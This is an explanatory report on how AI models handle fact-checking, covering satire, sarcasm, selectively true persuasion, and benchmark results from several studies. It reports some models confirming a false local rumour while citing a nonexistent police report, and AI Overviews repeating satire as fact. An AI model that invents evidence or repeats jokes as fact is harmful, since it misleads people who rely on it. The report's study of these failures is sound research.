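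Snopes ran into this difficulty in 2019, when it fact-checked a Babylon Bee article. A Georgia lawmaker had accused a customer of telling her to "go back", which he denied, and the Bee turned the dispute into a joke about a polite restaurant employee. Catholic News Agency's *Why the 'fact-checking' of Christian satire worries this Catholic writer* quotes the original fact-check, in which Snopes doubted that the piece counted as satire, called it an apparent attempt to "maximize the online indignation" and rated it false. The rating concerned the facts, but Snopes also accused the Bee of bad faith, which is much harder to establish.

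Others judge a post by what readers will take from it. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* reserves the "Satire" rating for posts that "a reasonable user would not immediately understand to be satirical". Lead Stories asks whether a reasonable person can tell that a story is a joke, and often reads the comments to see whether people take it at face value. Fact-checkers can then focus on the harm they are supposed to prevent, without guessing what the author was thinking.

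Someone has to decide how many people a joke must fool before it needs a correction. If 1% of a joke's two million viewers believe it, it has fooled 20,000 people, but the other 99% may find a correction absurd. Snopes says it writes about satire for the people who ask whether it is true. That works well for an article, which readers have to look up, but less well for a public reply or a note, which appears under the joke for everyone.

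Jude and Matamoros-Fernández think it is too narrow to judge a post only by whether it is true or whether people might misunderstand it. A joke built on a racist stereotype can do harm even if nobody takes it literally, and a false headline may make a fair point about a powerful person. In the notes they studied, volunteers corrected the fake detail and ignored the message. Their criticism is fair, but a checker who followed it would have to judge which targets deserve mockery, and readers with different politics would disagree about that.

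Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "intent". One is what the poster wants readers to understand. A checker has to consider this, or it will give the sarcastic resident a verdict on a claim he never made. The other is the poster's motive, such as amusement, profit or votes. Spitale and Germani use motive to separate disinformation, which people spread in order to cause harm, from misinformation, which they spread without meaning to. That distinction may matter to a platform deciding on a punishment, but it doesn't affect whether a claim about the council's drain repairs is true.

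### What satire labels do

In August 2019 Snopes added a "Labeled Satire" rating. *Let's Make Fact-Checking Even Better* (2019), published by Snopes, presented it as a way to separate satire from misinformation without acting as the "joke police". According to Snopes' *labeled satire*, the rating means that the creator or the wider audience calls the content satire, and leaves open whether it is. The Babylon Bee objected that this made its writers look like pretenders hiding behind the word, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which is linked to a conservative news site. Snopes told the foundation that the label came out of years of discussion.

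A second rating, which Snopes' *originated as satire* defines, covers jokes that someone has stripped of some of their satirical markings and posted elsewhere. It fits the Harwick screenshot exactly. Other organisations would probably label the same picture differently:

| | Headline on the satire site | Cropped screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes | Labeled Satire | Originated as Satire |
| Lead Stories | Satire | False, if the sharer presents it as real |
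| Meta | Satire, or no rating if the joke is immediately clear | Probably Satire |
| Community Notes | No note needed if it is clearly a joke | Misleading, because readers may miss the satire |

A researcher who scores a model against several organisations' verdicts may therefore count the same answer as right for one and wrong for another.

On Community Notes, a volunteer who classes a post as misleading can give as a reason that it is "a joke or satire that might be misinterpreted as fact". That judgment depends on how readers are likely to take the post, whatever the poster meant. Volunteers can also decide that a post needs no note because it is clearly a joke. In a note preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025), one volunteer complained that others were writing notes merely to point out jokes. Until X removed the question in 2024, volunteers could also record whether many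 or few people would believe a post.

AI note writers have to give at least one reason for calling a post misleading. X offers them a tag for misinterpreted satire and describes it as "Satire taken out of context". The screenshot clearly qualifies. The original headline might not, even if thousands of people believed it, because nobody had taken it out of context. The guide doesn't require a reason for a "not misleading" verdict, so the verdict may not show whether the AI recognised a joke or thought the statement was true.

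Meta's "Satire" label may become rarer. *How fact-checking works* still lists it among Meta's ratings, but Meta's *Community Notes* describes tests of user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries. Meta plans to replace fact-checkers there with these notes, as it did in the United States, once it is confident that the notes work.

### Persuading with true but selected facts

Now suppose the council leader posts, "We repaired 120 drains this year, twice as many as last year." Both figures are correct, and she isn't joking. Many readers will conclude that the drains are in good condition, because she doesn't mention the 280 that are still blocked.

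Grice notes that what a speaker says can be true while what the speaker implies is false. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil seeking a philosophy job and praises only his English and attendance. The teacher expects the reader to notice the omission and conclude that the pupil is bad at philosophy. The council leader also leaves out information her audience needs, but she benefits only if they don't notice.

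Every post leaves something out, so an omission should count against a post only if the missing fact would change the conclusion readers draw. PolitiFact defines its "Mostly False" label the same way. In the post's defense, voters may well expect campaigns to be one-sided and allow for it, but they still wouldn't know that 280 drains are blocked.

Meta rates posts "Missing Context" when they imply a false claim without stating it, for example by using selected data. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company generally labels these posts without limiting their reach, whereas it shows "False" and "Partly False" posts to fewer people. Meta exempts politicians' own speech from fact-checking, so fact-checkers couldn't rate the leader's post about 120 drains, or even her false claim to have repaired them all, but they could rate a supporter's post that repeated either one.

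The intent to persuade doesn't make a post misleading, since a campaign can persuade people with a complete account. A post can also mislead by accident. A resident might share the leader's figures without knowing about the other drains, and readers would get the same false impression. The same reply works for both the leader and the resident: "The figures are right, but 280 of the 400 blocked drains still need repair." It shows that the problem is the implied claim, without accusing anyone of lying. If a model answered only "misleading", the council leader could truthfully reply that she never said the drains were all fixed.

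## Tests of whether models recognise satire, sarcasm and persuasion

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises satire is to ask it whether a text is satirical or factual. Software was scoring well on such tests years before ChatGPT. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, trained simple statistical classifiers on about 60,000 articles from satirical websites and ordinary news publishers. In a random test set, 98.7% of the articles flagged as satire were satirical, and 95.2% of all satirical articles were flagged.

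Scores like these can be misleading because a random test set contains articles from the same websites as the training set. A classifier can learn a site's house style, or names that often appear on it, without learning what makes a story satirical. McHardy and colleagues found in 2019 that satire detectors were doing this, according to the review of earlier work in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026). An LLM may also recognise articles from its training text, which probably includes the best-known satire sites.

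A fact-checker also needs to tell satire from fake news, not only from real news. According to *WISE* (2025), classifiers trained to separate satire from real news often flag fake news as satire too, because satire and fake news are worded alike. Such a classifier detects text that isn't ordinary news, but it can't determine whether the writer was joking or lying.

### Romanian satire with the names removed

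Smădu and colleagues made it harder for models to rely on the source. They used 13,873 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news outlets, and human annotators had labelled each sentence. Tags replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The models received one sentence at a time, without its headline, outlet or surrounding sentences.

The researchers also used software to add English, German, French or Italian words to the sentences, since many Romanians live abroad and mix languages. People checked a sample and kept 391 sentences, all variants of the same 50 or so originals. The table shows macro F1, on which random guessing would score about 0.5 at best.

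| Model | Original Romanian sentences | Mixed-language sentences checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 0.78 | 0.73 |

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, did only a little better than guessing on the checked sentences. But that set was built from so few original sentences that a handful of hard ones could lower every model's score, and differences of two or three points between models mean little.

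Some sentences may also be impossible to identify as satire on their own. In "The council has repaired every drain in Harwick", the model would see a tag in place of the town's name, and the sentence is funny only to a reader who knows the context, such as the state of the drains. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that the signs of satire are spread unevenly through an article, so a model that fails on a single sentence might do much better with the whole article.

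The direction of the errors matters more for fact-checking, and most of the models saw satire where there was none. Gemma 3 27B called 76% of the factual Romanian sentences satirical, and 98% after the researchers replaced random words with foreign ones. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged between 26% and 30% of factual sentences in the mixed-language versions. If satire were rare, say one sentence in twenty, only about one in six of GPT-5 mini's flags would be right, even if it caught all the satire. A fact-checker built on it would treat many sincere falsehoods as satire.

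Asking models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. On the checked sentences, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and left Gemma 4 31B's almost unchanged. The score of RoLlama 3.1 8B, a model adapted to Romanian, fell from 0.55 to 0.47 because it tended to treat colloquial expressions as signs of satire in its reasoning.

Gemma got the best score in the table after extra training on the task. Some of that gain may again come from recognising the style of particular outlets, even with the names removed, because the training and test sentences came from the same collection.

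### Sarcasm, jokes built on false claims, and pictures

The evidence on sarcasm is older. *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark that divides sarcasm into seven types, cites 2024 work in which LLMs generally classified sarcasm poorly. It attributes this to sarcasm's dependence on the speaker's intent, on emotion and on what speaker and listener both know. This explanation fits Grice's account of irony. The 2024 results are weak evidence about current models.

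Satire tests usually treat a text as either a joke or a claim. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) covers comments that are both, because they build a joke on a fabricated claim. One comment presents nudity as "the new immunity booster". Its label in the dataset is highly satirical, but one model rated its satire as low. The best of nine models chose the correct level of satire, out of three, 42% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. These were small models such as BERT and BART, which are far weaker than current chatbots. Such comments are still worth testing because a reader can get the joke and still believe the claim behind it.

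Smădu and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Li and colleagues in which models that used both images and text detected satire better than models that used only one. Often the absurdity came from combining the two, such as an ordinary headline beside an unrelated photograph.

### Persuasion techniques

FakeSpotter, the risk-scoring tool described in the previous section, depends on a model's ability to notice persuasion. GPT-4o mini scores 19 features, including manipulative intent, an opponent portrayed as a secretive threat, and the argument that something must be true because everyone believes it. A statistical formula then turns the scores into the risk estimate.

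Spitale and Germani tested the formula on 153 texts, separate from the 611 they had used to build it. Macro F1 was 0.79. The tool wrongly flagged 16 of the 74 true texts and missed 16 of the 79 false ones. That is a respectable result for a tool that doesn't look anything up, but the researchers had labelled most of the texts themselves, and other people might have labelled some differently.

The result is only indirect evidence that GPT-4o mini recognises persuasion, because the answer key recorded whether each text was true, not which techniques it used. The model may not have told the techniques apart very well. In short texts, its scores for emotional language and manipulative intent were closely correlated (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Perhaps manipulative posts are nearly always emotional, or perhaps the model formed one general impression and based its scores for several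 techniques on it.

Persuasion is also an unreliable sign of falsehood. Spitale and Germani accept that a true text can score high if it is angry or illogical. The Harwick council leader's post about 120 repaired drains is misleading but would probably score low because it is calm and consistent.

Irony causes more trouble for FakeSpotter than its separate caution index suggests, because the tool also uses the irony score directly in its risk estimate for texts of up to 80 words. In the training data, false short texts had higher irony scores than true ones, and irony was among the five features that moved the estimates most on the test set. A short joke may therefore get a higher risk estimate partly because it is ironic. Spitale and Germani say the tool can't separate irony from misinformation when a text also scores high on other features. Satire uses the same emotional language, villains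 and unfalsifiable claims as misinformation, and they regard this as a limit on any method that judges wording without knowing the author's intent or the wider context.

### Real celebrity news that models call fake

Misjudging the kind of text can lead a model to a wrong verdict even when the text isn't a joke. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity stories that researchers have labelled real or fake. The models saw only the text, couldn't search the web, and had to answer "real" or "fake" with a one-sentence reason.

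Lai compared 1,421 pieces of entertainment gossip with 379 pieces of hard news. All the articles were real, so any "fake" verdict was an error. The hard news was also largely about show business, but it covered matters such as an arrest warrant or the toxicology findings after the musician Prince's death.

| Model | Entertainment articles called fake | Hard-news articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
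| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly distrusted entertainment news more, while Claude and Gemini did not. This doesn't show that Claude and Gemini are better checkers, because a model that answered "real" every time would get a perfect score on this test. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of the fake articles, but Lai doesn't report that figure for the other models.

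The breathless style of gossip probably doesn't explain on its own why the models call real entertainment articles fake. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the articles as sober news reports and gave both versions to all four models. DeepSeek called five of the originals and five of the rewrites fake, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones. GPT-5.2 got worse, going from 11 mistakes to 16. However, the test didn't isolate tone, because the rewrites were also about 40% shorter and lost nearly half of the named people, places and organisations. GPT-5.2 might have called more of the sober versions fake because they had fewer names and details for it to recognise.

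Lai also read the reasons the models gave for 85 of their mistakes. In about a third of the cases, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as unverifiable, although reporters can confirm a divorce from court filings or a spokesperson. In another quarter, it dismissed entertainment journalism as a whole. A few cases showed both patterns, and the remaining third showed neither. One person sorted the cases, and a model's stated reason isn't always what produced its verdict. Still, the first pattern is a recognisable fact-checking error, in which the model had no evidence either way and answered "fake" instead of saying so. The prompt made this error more likely because it allowed only "real" or "fake" as answers.

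A different prompt helped DeepSeek. When Lai told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it corrected 77 of its 155 mistakes and caught about as many fake articles as before. In a small trial with the same prompt, GPT-5.2 corrected only 3 of its 33 mistakes and got seven answers wrong that it had previously got right.

Even DeepSeek's improvement is less certain than it looks. Lai had first repeated the original prompt on all 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake. Although the model was set to vary its answers as little as possible, it changed its verdict on 94. The 155 were the articles it called fake both times, and some of those verdicts would presumably have changed on a third attempt, whatever the prompt.

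### Questions that take a joke for granted

Someone who believes a satirical story may ask a chatbot a question that assumes the story is true, without showing it the story. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 such questions in English, French and Spanish, based on material from satire sites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi and from ironic forum posts.

One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. The researchers' example of a bad answer claimed that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders, and cited reports in *Le Monde*. An answer passed if it stated that the model knew of no such plan, stated that the event had never happened, or repeated the joke but made clear that it was one. Three LLMs judged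 each answer by majority vote, using a note that explained the satire.

About half of the questions came with an instruction to be brief, such as answering in a few words. This made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, with scores falling by up to 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 were among those affected, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were not. This is probably because the shortest natural answer to "Which country?" is the name of a country, while rejecting the question takes at least a sentence. Community Notes and public replies on social media are usually short too.

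These models are old now, but newer ones may not be much better. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with models from the same companies about 18 months older and found little or no improvement in factual reliability. Models that reason before answering were better at refuting a false claim when the user stated it openly, but not when the question took the claim for granted. Berenstein doesn't give separate results for satire, but the update kept the original method, and all the original questions of this kind came from satirical material. The post is inconsistent about whether more capable models resist such questions better. Berenstein writes at one point that they do, and at another that resistance has almost no link with how highly users rate a model.

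*Phare* comes closer than the other tests here to measuring both how models read intent and how they judge facts, because it starts with satire and checks whether models give false answers. But the models never saw the satire itself. They were asked a serious question containing a false assumption, so a bad answer could mean either that the model remembered the satire as news or that it went along with the user and made up the details. Smădu and colleagues tested whether models recognised satire but did not ask them to judge the facts, while Lai collected verdicts only on sincere articles.

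None of these studies therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong verdict because it misread the tone. A direct test could borrow the method researchers already use to separate search errors from errors of judgement. The model would check each post twice, once as it appeared and once with a line stating how the poster meant it. If adding that line changed the verdict on the Harwick resident's sarcastic post from "false" to a sensible reply, the first error came from misreading him. Otherwise, it came from a later step.

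### Jokes that turn up as evidence

A model can also encounter satire in its search results when the user is neither joking nor fooled by satire. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd ones. Google's *AI Overviews* explains what went wrong and confirms two of the best-known examples. The confirmation matters because Google says a very large number of the screenshots in circulation were fake.

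One summary gave a serious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Digital Trends reported that the advice came from The Onion. According to Google, the article had also been republished on the website of a company that makes geological software, where a page about rocks would not look out of place. Hardly anyone has written seriously about eating rocks, so the joke was one of the only pages on the subject. A subject like this, with so few reliable pages that a search mostly finds unreliable ones, is called a data void. The summary accurately repeated its source and linked to it, rather than inventing the advice.

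The other example was a suggestion to use glue to stick cheese to pizza, which Google traced to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. Forums are hard for a system like this to use because they also contain a lot of good first-hand advice, often in the same joking tone.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It limited how much the summaries could draw on satire and humour, and restricted the use of forum posts and similar material where they might give misleading advice. It also improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they wouldn't produce a summary. The company doesn't say how its software identifies satire, which is difficult once a page has been copied.

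A case from the following spring shows why. In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published an April Fools' story claiming that the town had a world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He had made up the figure and a quote from a resident. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but a larger news site copied it the next day, and he couldn't get the copy taken down. He told the BBC that when he searched for his old stories on 1 April 2025, he found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the highest concentration of roundabouts in the world (*Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*). A website for learner drivers had also repeated the claim.

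Google told the BBC that it was looking into the matter. A filter for well-known satire sites would have missed this story, because Black's site publishes real news the rest of the year. The claim also isn't absurd, since Cwmbran is a planned town with many roundabouts. A model that checked the record by counting the pages that mention it would have found several that agreed, although they all came from the same joke.

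## Tests against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers

Most accuracy figures for AI fact-checking come from tests that count how often a model's verdict matches the one professional fact-checkers published. These tests don't assess how well the model reads tone or intent.

### Early tests

In one of the first large tests, Hoes and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT whether 12,784 fact-checked statements were true or false. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports ChatGPT's score on this test as 72%, while *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports it as nearly 70%.

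The statements came from PolitiFact, where most claims turn out to be wrong or misleading, so ChatGPT's 70% may be no better than the score from always answering "false". In the sample that DeVerna and colleagues later drew from the site, that strategy would have scored 75% if Half True counted as false, and 60% if it counted as true. ChatGPT wasn't using that strategy, since it was more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

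The results were much worse with all six PolitiFact labels. ChatGPT correctly labelled only 10% of the True claims, and its best result was 47%, on Mostly True. Quelle and Bovet (2024) connected models to a Google search, which improved their answers when they chose only between true and false. On the six-label scale, accuracy still ranged from 0% to 86%.

### Fifteen models and six labels

DeVerna and colleagues repeated the six-label test on newer models. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each prompt included the claim, the name of whoever made it and a definition of each label. The models could also answer "not enough information", which earned no credit.

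The models date from mid-2024 to March 2025. The table gives macro F1 for most of them, and the others scored within the same ranges. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the models six summaries of PolitiFact articles instead of a web search.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
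| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

All the models did badly when they answered from memory. GPT-4o chose the right label for 27% of the claims, less than the 31% it would have got by answering "False" every time. The rating scale partly explains the low scores, since calling a Pants on Fire claim False counted as a mistake. Professional fact-checkers don't always agree either.

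Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's scored slightly lower with it. The Gemini models may have hardly used their search results, since Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. GPT-4o's search version gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and 46% linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Much of its improvement therefore probably came from finding the published verdict.

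### Summaries that contained the answer

The scores of about 0.9 in the last column need even more careful reading. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, software then picked the six most similar summaries. In 98% of cases, these included the summary of the article about that claim, so the model only had to recognise the right summary and copy its label.

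The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The best combination, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, scored 0.92. It almost never used "Pants on Fire" wrongly. A model working from evidence alone would surely do so sometimes, because the line between a false claim and a ridiculous one is a matter of taste. Yet GPT-4o gave that label to only 64% of the claims that deserved it, compared with at least 93% for each of the other labels. The software found the right summary less often for Pants on Fire claims, and when the summary was missing, the model seems to have used "False" instead.

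DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation of LLMs is access to the right information, "not how models reason over information". Their experiment can't establish this, because a model can copy a verdict without reasoning about the evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave a small model complete evidence without a verdict, it still made many mistakes.

Finding an existing fact-check is still useful, since old rumours keep coming back. But a chatbot would also have to detect when no fact-check has been published, and the models did this poorly. They often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing, and many of their "not enough information" answers came when they had been given that summary.

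### The political lean of the sources

DeVerna and colleagues also found that the two OpenAI search models cited PolitiFact most often and frequently cited FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, considers almost 99% of the cited sources credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center.

The researchers estimated each site's political lean from data on who had shared links to it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it and 1 if only Republicans did. PolitiFact scores about −0.3. The citations as a whole also leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact.

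This measure describes a site's audience, so a site can score as left-leaning without publishing anything slanted. The lean could come from the models, from the search engine behind them, or from the reliable pages on these subjects having more Democratic readers. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it didn't test whether the choice of sources changed any verdicts. But a conservative who distrusts CNN and PolitiFact has little reason to trust an answer that cites them, even if it is correct.

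### Claims newer than the models

All of PolitiFact's verdicts in that test were online before the researchers ran it, so the models could have had access to them. VeriTaS, the collection of posts scored on four properties, avoids this problem by adding new claims every quarter. Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 claims from January to March 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. In the tests with search, their software discarded pages published after the claim, so the models shouldn't have been able to find the fact-check.

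The models predicted each claim's overall score, from −1 to 1. A clearly negative score means the claim is "compromised", a clearly positive score means it is "intact", and a score near 0 means "uncertain". Half the claims were compromised and half were intact. In the table below, accuracy is the share of claims that the model put in the right category, and error is the average squared difference between the predicted and correct scores. A model that always answers 0 has an error of about 1, and answering 1 when the correct score is −1 gives a squared error of 4 for that claim.

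| Model | Accuracy from memory | Error from memory | Accuracy with search | Error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 0.45 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.63 | 91% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 70% | 0.89 | 87% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 0.70 | 77% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77% | 0.68 | 87% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 0.64 | 83% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 0.83 | 60% | 0.84 |
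| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 0.94 | 50% | 0.86 |

The two measures rank the models differently because caution affects them differently. From memory, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error but was right only 62% of the time, presumably because it often chose scores near the middle. Gemini 3 Flash was less cautious and was right more often, but its mistakes were larger.

Search helped the newer models a great deal, even when they couldn't access the fact-checks, but it helped GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick much less. Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 acceptable, and no model's error was that low. Claude's error of 0.18 is what a checker would get by completely reversing one verdict in 22 and scoring the rest perfectly.

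Claims with video were the hardest for almost every model. Most models received only five still frames and a transcript, which would explain some of the difficulty. But Gemini 3 Flash can process video directly, and its error with search was still twice as high on video claims (0.33) as on text-only claims (0.16).

Many of the models also rated intact claims too harshly, which would produce many false alarms in an ordinary feed. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of only 0.05 on compromised claims but 1.21 on intact ones, the same as if it had reversed the verdict on three in ten intact claims and scored the rest perfectly. With search, its errors were closer, at 0.13 and 0.64, and Claude's were about equal, at 0.20 and 0.16.

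These figures come from single runs. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of the early 2026 claims right, but only 73% in a sample reaching back to 2020. The lower figure is hard to explain, because older claims ought to be easier, as they were for Gemini 3 Flash.

### How language models shaped the test

LLMs did most of the building of VeriTaS. Four of them set the correct scores, and versions of three of those four were then tested on it. The models had access to the fact-check when they assigned the scores but not when they were tested, which reduces the circularity. People who read the same articles agreed with the LLMs in 97.5% of 204 cases on whether a claim was intact, compromised or uncertain.

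Intact claims are harder to collect because fact-checkers seldom write about claims that hold up. Only about 0.3% of the reviews collected for VeriTaS yielded one, so LLMs made most of the intact claims by correcting compromised ones. For example, the Harwick flood post might become "This photograph shows Station Road in Harwick during the flood of 2019". A second check rejected 23% of the rewritten claims, for reasons such as that nobody would bother to share them.

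Models might learn to recognise such sentences by their style. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this by comparing 147 genuine intact claims with 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2 got 71% of the genuine claims right and 66% of the rewritten ones, and Gemini 3 Pro got 88% and 84%. The rewritten claims were no easier to classify, although GPT-5.2's average error on them was somewhat lower. But a corrected rumour isn't a typical true post, so these results may not predict how often a model would wrongly flag ordinary news or a photograph posted by a neighbour.

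The test also uses claims that LLMs have already identified in posts and rewritten as clear statements, with any pictures they need, whereas a chatbot has to do this itself. VeriTaS also ignores the poster's intent, so it usually counts satire as compromised.

### Leakage

Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search on 2,500 claims from 2020 to early 2026 to see how much they benefit from having read about old claims. The average error rose from about 0.6 for claims that predated a model's knowledge cutoff to more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Later claims more often include video, but the error also rose on text-only claims.

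Part of this rise is leakage, but some of it may be legitimate, since a model trained on news from 2024 has more information about 2024. Without search, though, that training won't help it check this week's rumours.

Guo and colleagues found a smaller gap on Chinese news claims, about half of them true. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 77% on claims from before their cutoffs and 70% on later ones. GPT-4o did best on both, with 86% and 76%.

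Saju and colleagues found the reverse when they tested five older models on 61,514 claims. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66% on claims from before its cutoff to 80% on later claims, and GPT-4o's rose from 73% to 80%. They suggest that OpenAI may have kept training its models after the official cutoff, or that the models judge claims by their wording and plausibility.

A change in the claims could also explain it. All the claims from after 2020 came from ClaimReview, a format in which fact-checkers publish their verdicts for search engines, while the older ones came from a separate collection. Almost none of the ClaimReview claims collected for VeriTaS held up. If the newer claims here were also nearly all false, a model inclined to answer "false" would score higher on them without any additional knowledge. VeriTaS avoids this problem by including equal numbers of intact and compromised claims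 in every quarter.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to the model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, looked for signs of leakage in claims from the last quarter of 2025. For one version of Qwen 3.5, whose cutoff is unknown, 35% of the claims appeared contaminated on a measure of shared wording, and 51% and 56% on two measures of similar meaning. The VeriTaS test used a different version and claims from one quarter later, but the result is a reason to be careful with models whose developers don't publish a cutoff.

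To check their results on scientific claims, Ghafoor and colleagues tested ten newer claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B still called most of them incorrect. But all the claims were false, as in the main test, so a model that tended to doubt any claim would also have done well.

The order of items in a test file can also give away the answers. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to tell a genuine scientific table or figure from a doctored copy. The practice file always listed the genuine one first. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 which of two images supported a claim, it was right 97% of the time in the original order and 82% when they swapped the images. The model tended to prefer the first image, which raised its score in the original order.

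### Differences between languages

Saju and colleagues collected claims in 30 languages. Models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" to each claim, without searching. They also used GPT-3.5 to separate claims stated as facts from those that expressed a belief or judgement, which they call opinions.

| Model | Gave no verdict | Accuracy when it gave one | On facts | On opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
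| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 43% | 61% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it gave a verdict, but it gave one so rarely that it was right on only 42% of all claims, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Whether that makes GPT-4o worse depends on what users do when they get no verdict. If they then check another source, no verdict is better than a wrong one.

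GPT-3.5's error rate was 50% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, compared with 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Some of these differences may have little to do with language, because the claims in each language came from different fact-checkers, who choose different subjects and use different labels. A statistical analysis that controlled for several features of the claims still found Arabic, Italian and Polish harder than English.

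The gap between English and other languages seems smaller in newer models. In VeriTaS, Claude Opus 4.6 with search had nearly the same error on English claims (0.17) as on non-English claims (0.19). GPT-5.2 did noticeably worse outside English (0.39 against 0.26), as did Qwen 3.5. However, the non-English figure combines 53 languages, and Spanish and Hindi make up more than a quarter of the non-English claims in the full collection, so a model could fail badly in Serbian without much effect on the average.

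Poor evidence may reduce accuracy more in some languages than in others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tested small versions of Llama and Qwen in four languages after making the evidence misleading or incomplete. Accuracy fell further in the languages with less training text. Translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered part of the loss.

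### Kinds of claim

All five models that Saju and colleagues tested did worse on claims stated as facts than on opinions, by 10 to 19 points. The opinions were checkable claims in opinionated language, since the researchers had already removed claims that nobody could verify. They attribute the gap to models relying on tone and plausibility, which make an angry exaggeration easier to detect than a dry but wrong statistic. That fits the results by subject, where GPT-3.5 got 37% of claims about the economy and the environment wrong, compared with 22% of those about health.

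Guo and colleagues compared accuracy on their Chinese claims across seven subjects. Average accuracy was highest for culture (83%) and politics (80%), and lowest for everyday life (70%) and disasters (69%). The result for culture is misleading, because 79% of those claims were true and a model could score almost as well by labeling every claim true. True and false claims about disasters were about equally common, so the 69% reflects more skill than it seems to.

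Without search, some models invent evidence about local events. Guo and colleagues describe a false rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model confirmed the story and cited a police report and the local government, but the police had found that no such case existed.

When the smaller models in that study made a mistake, they usually called a true claim false. Yi-1.5-6B, for instance, was right about 60% of the time but had an F1 score of only 0.36.

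### Newer models

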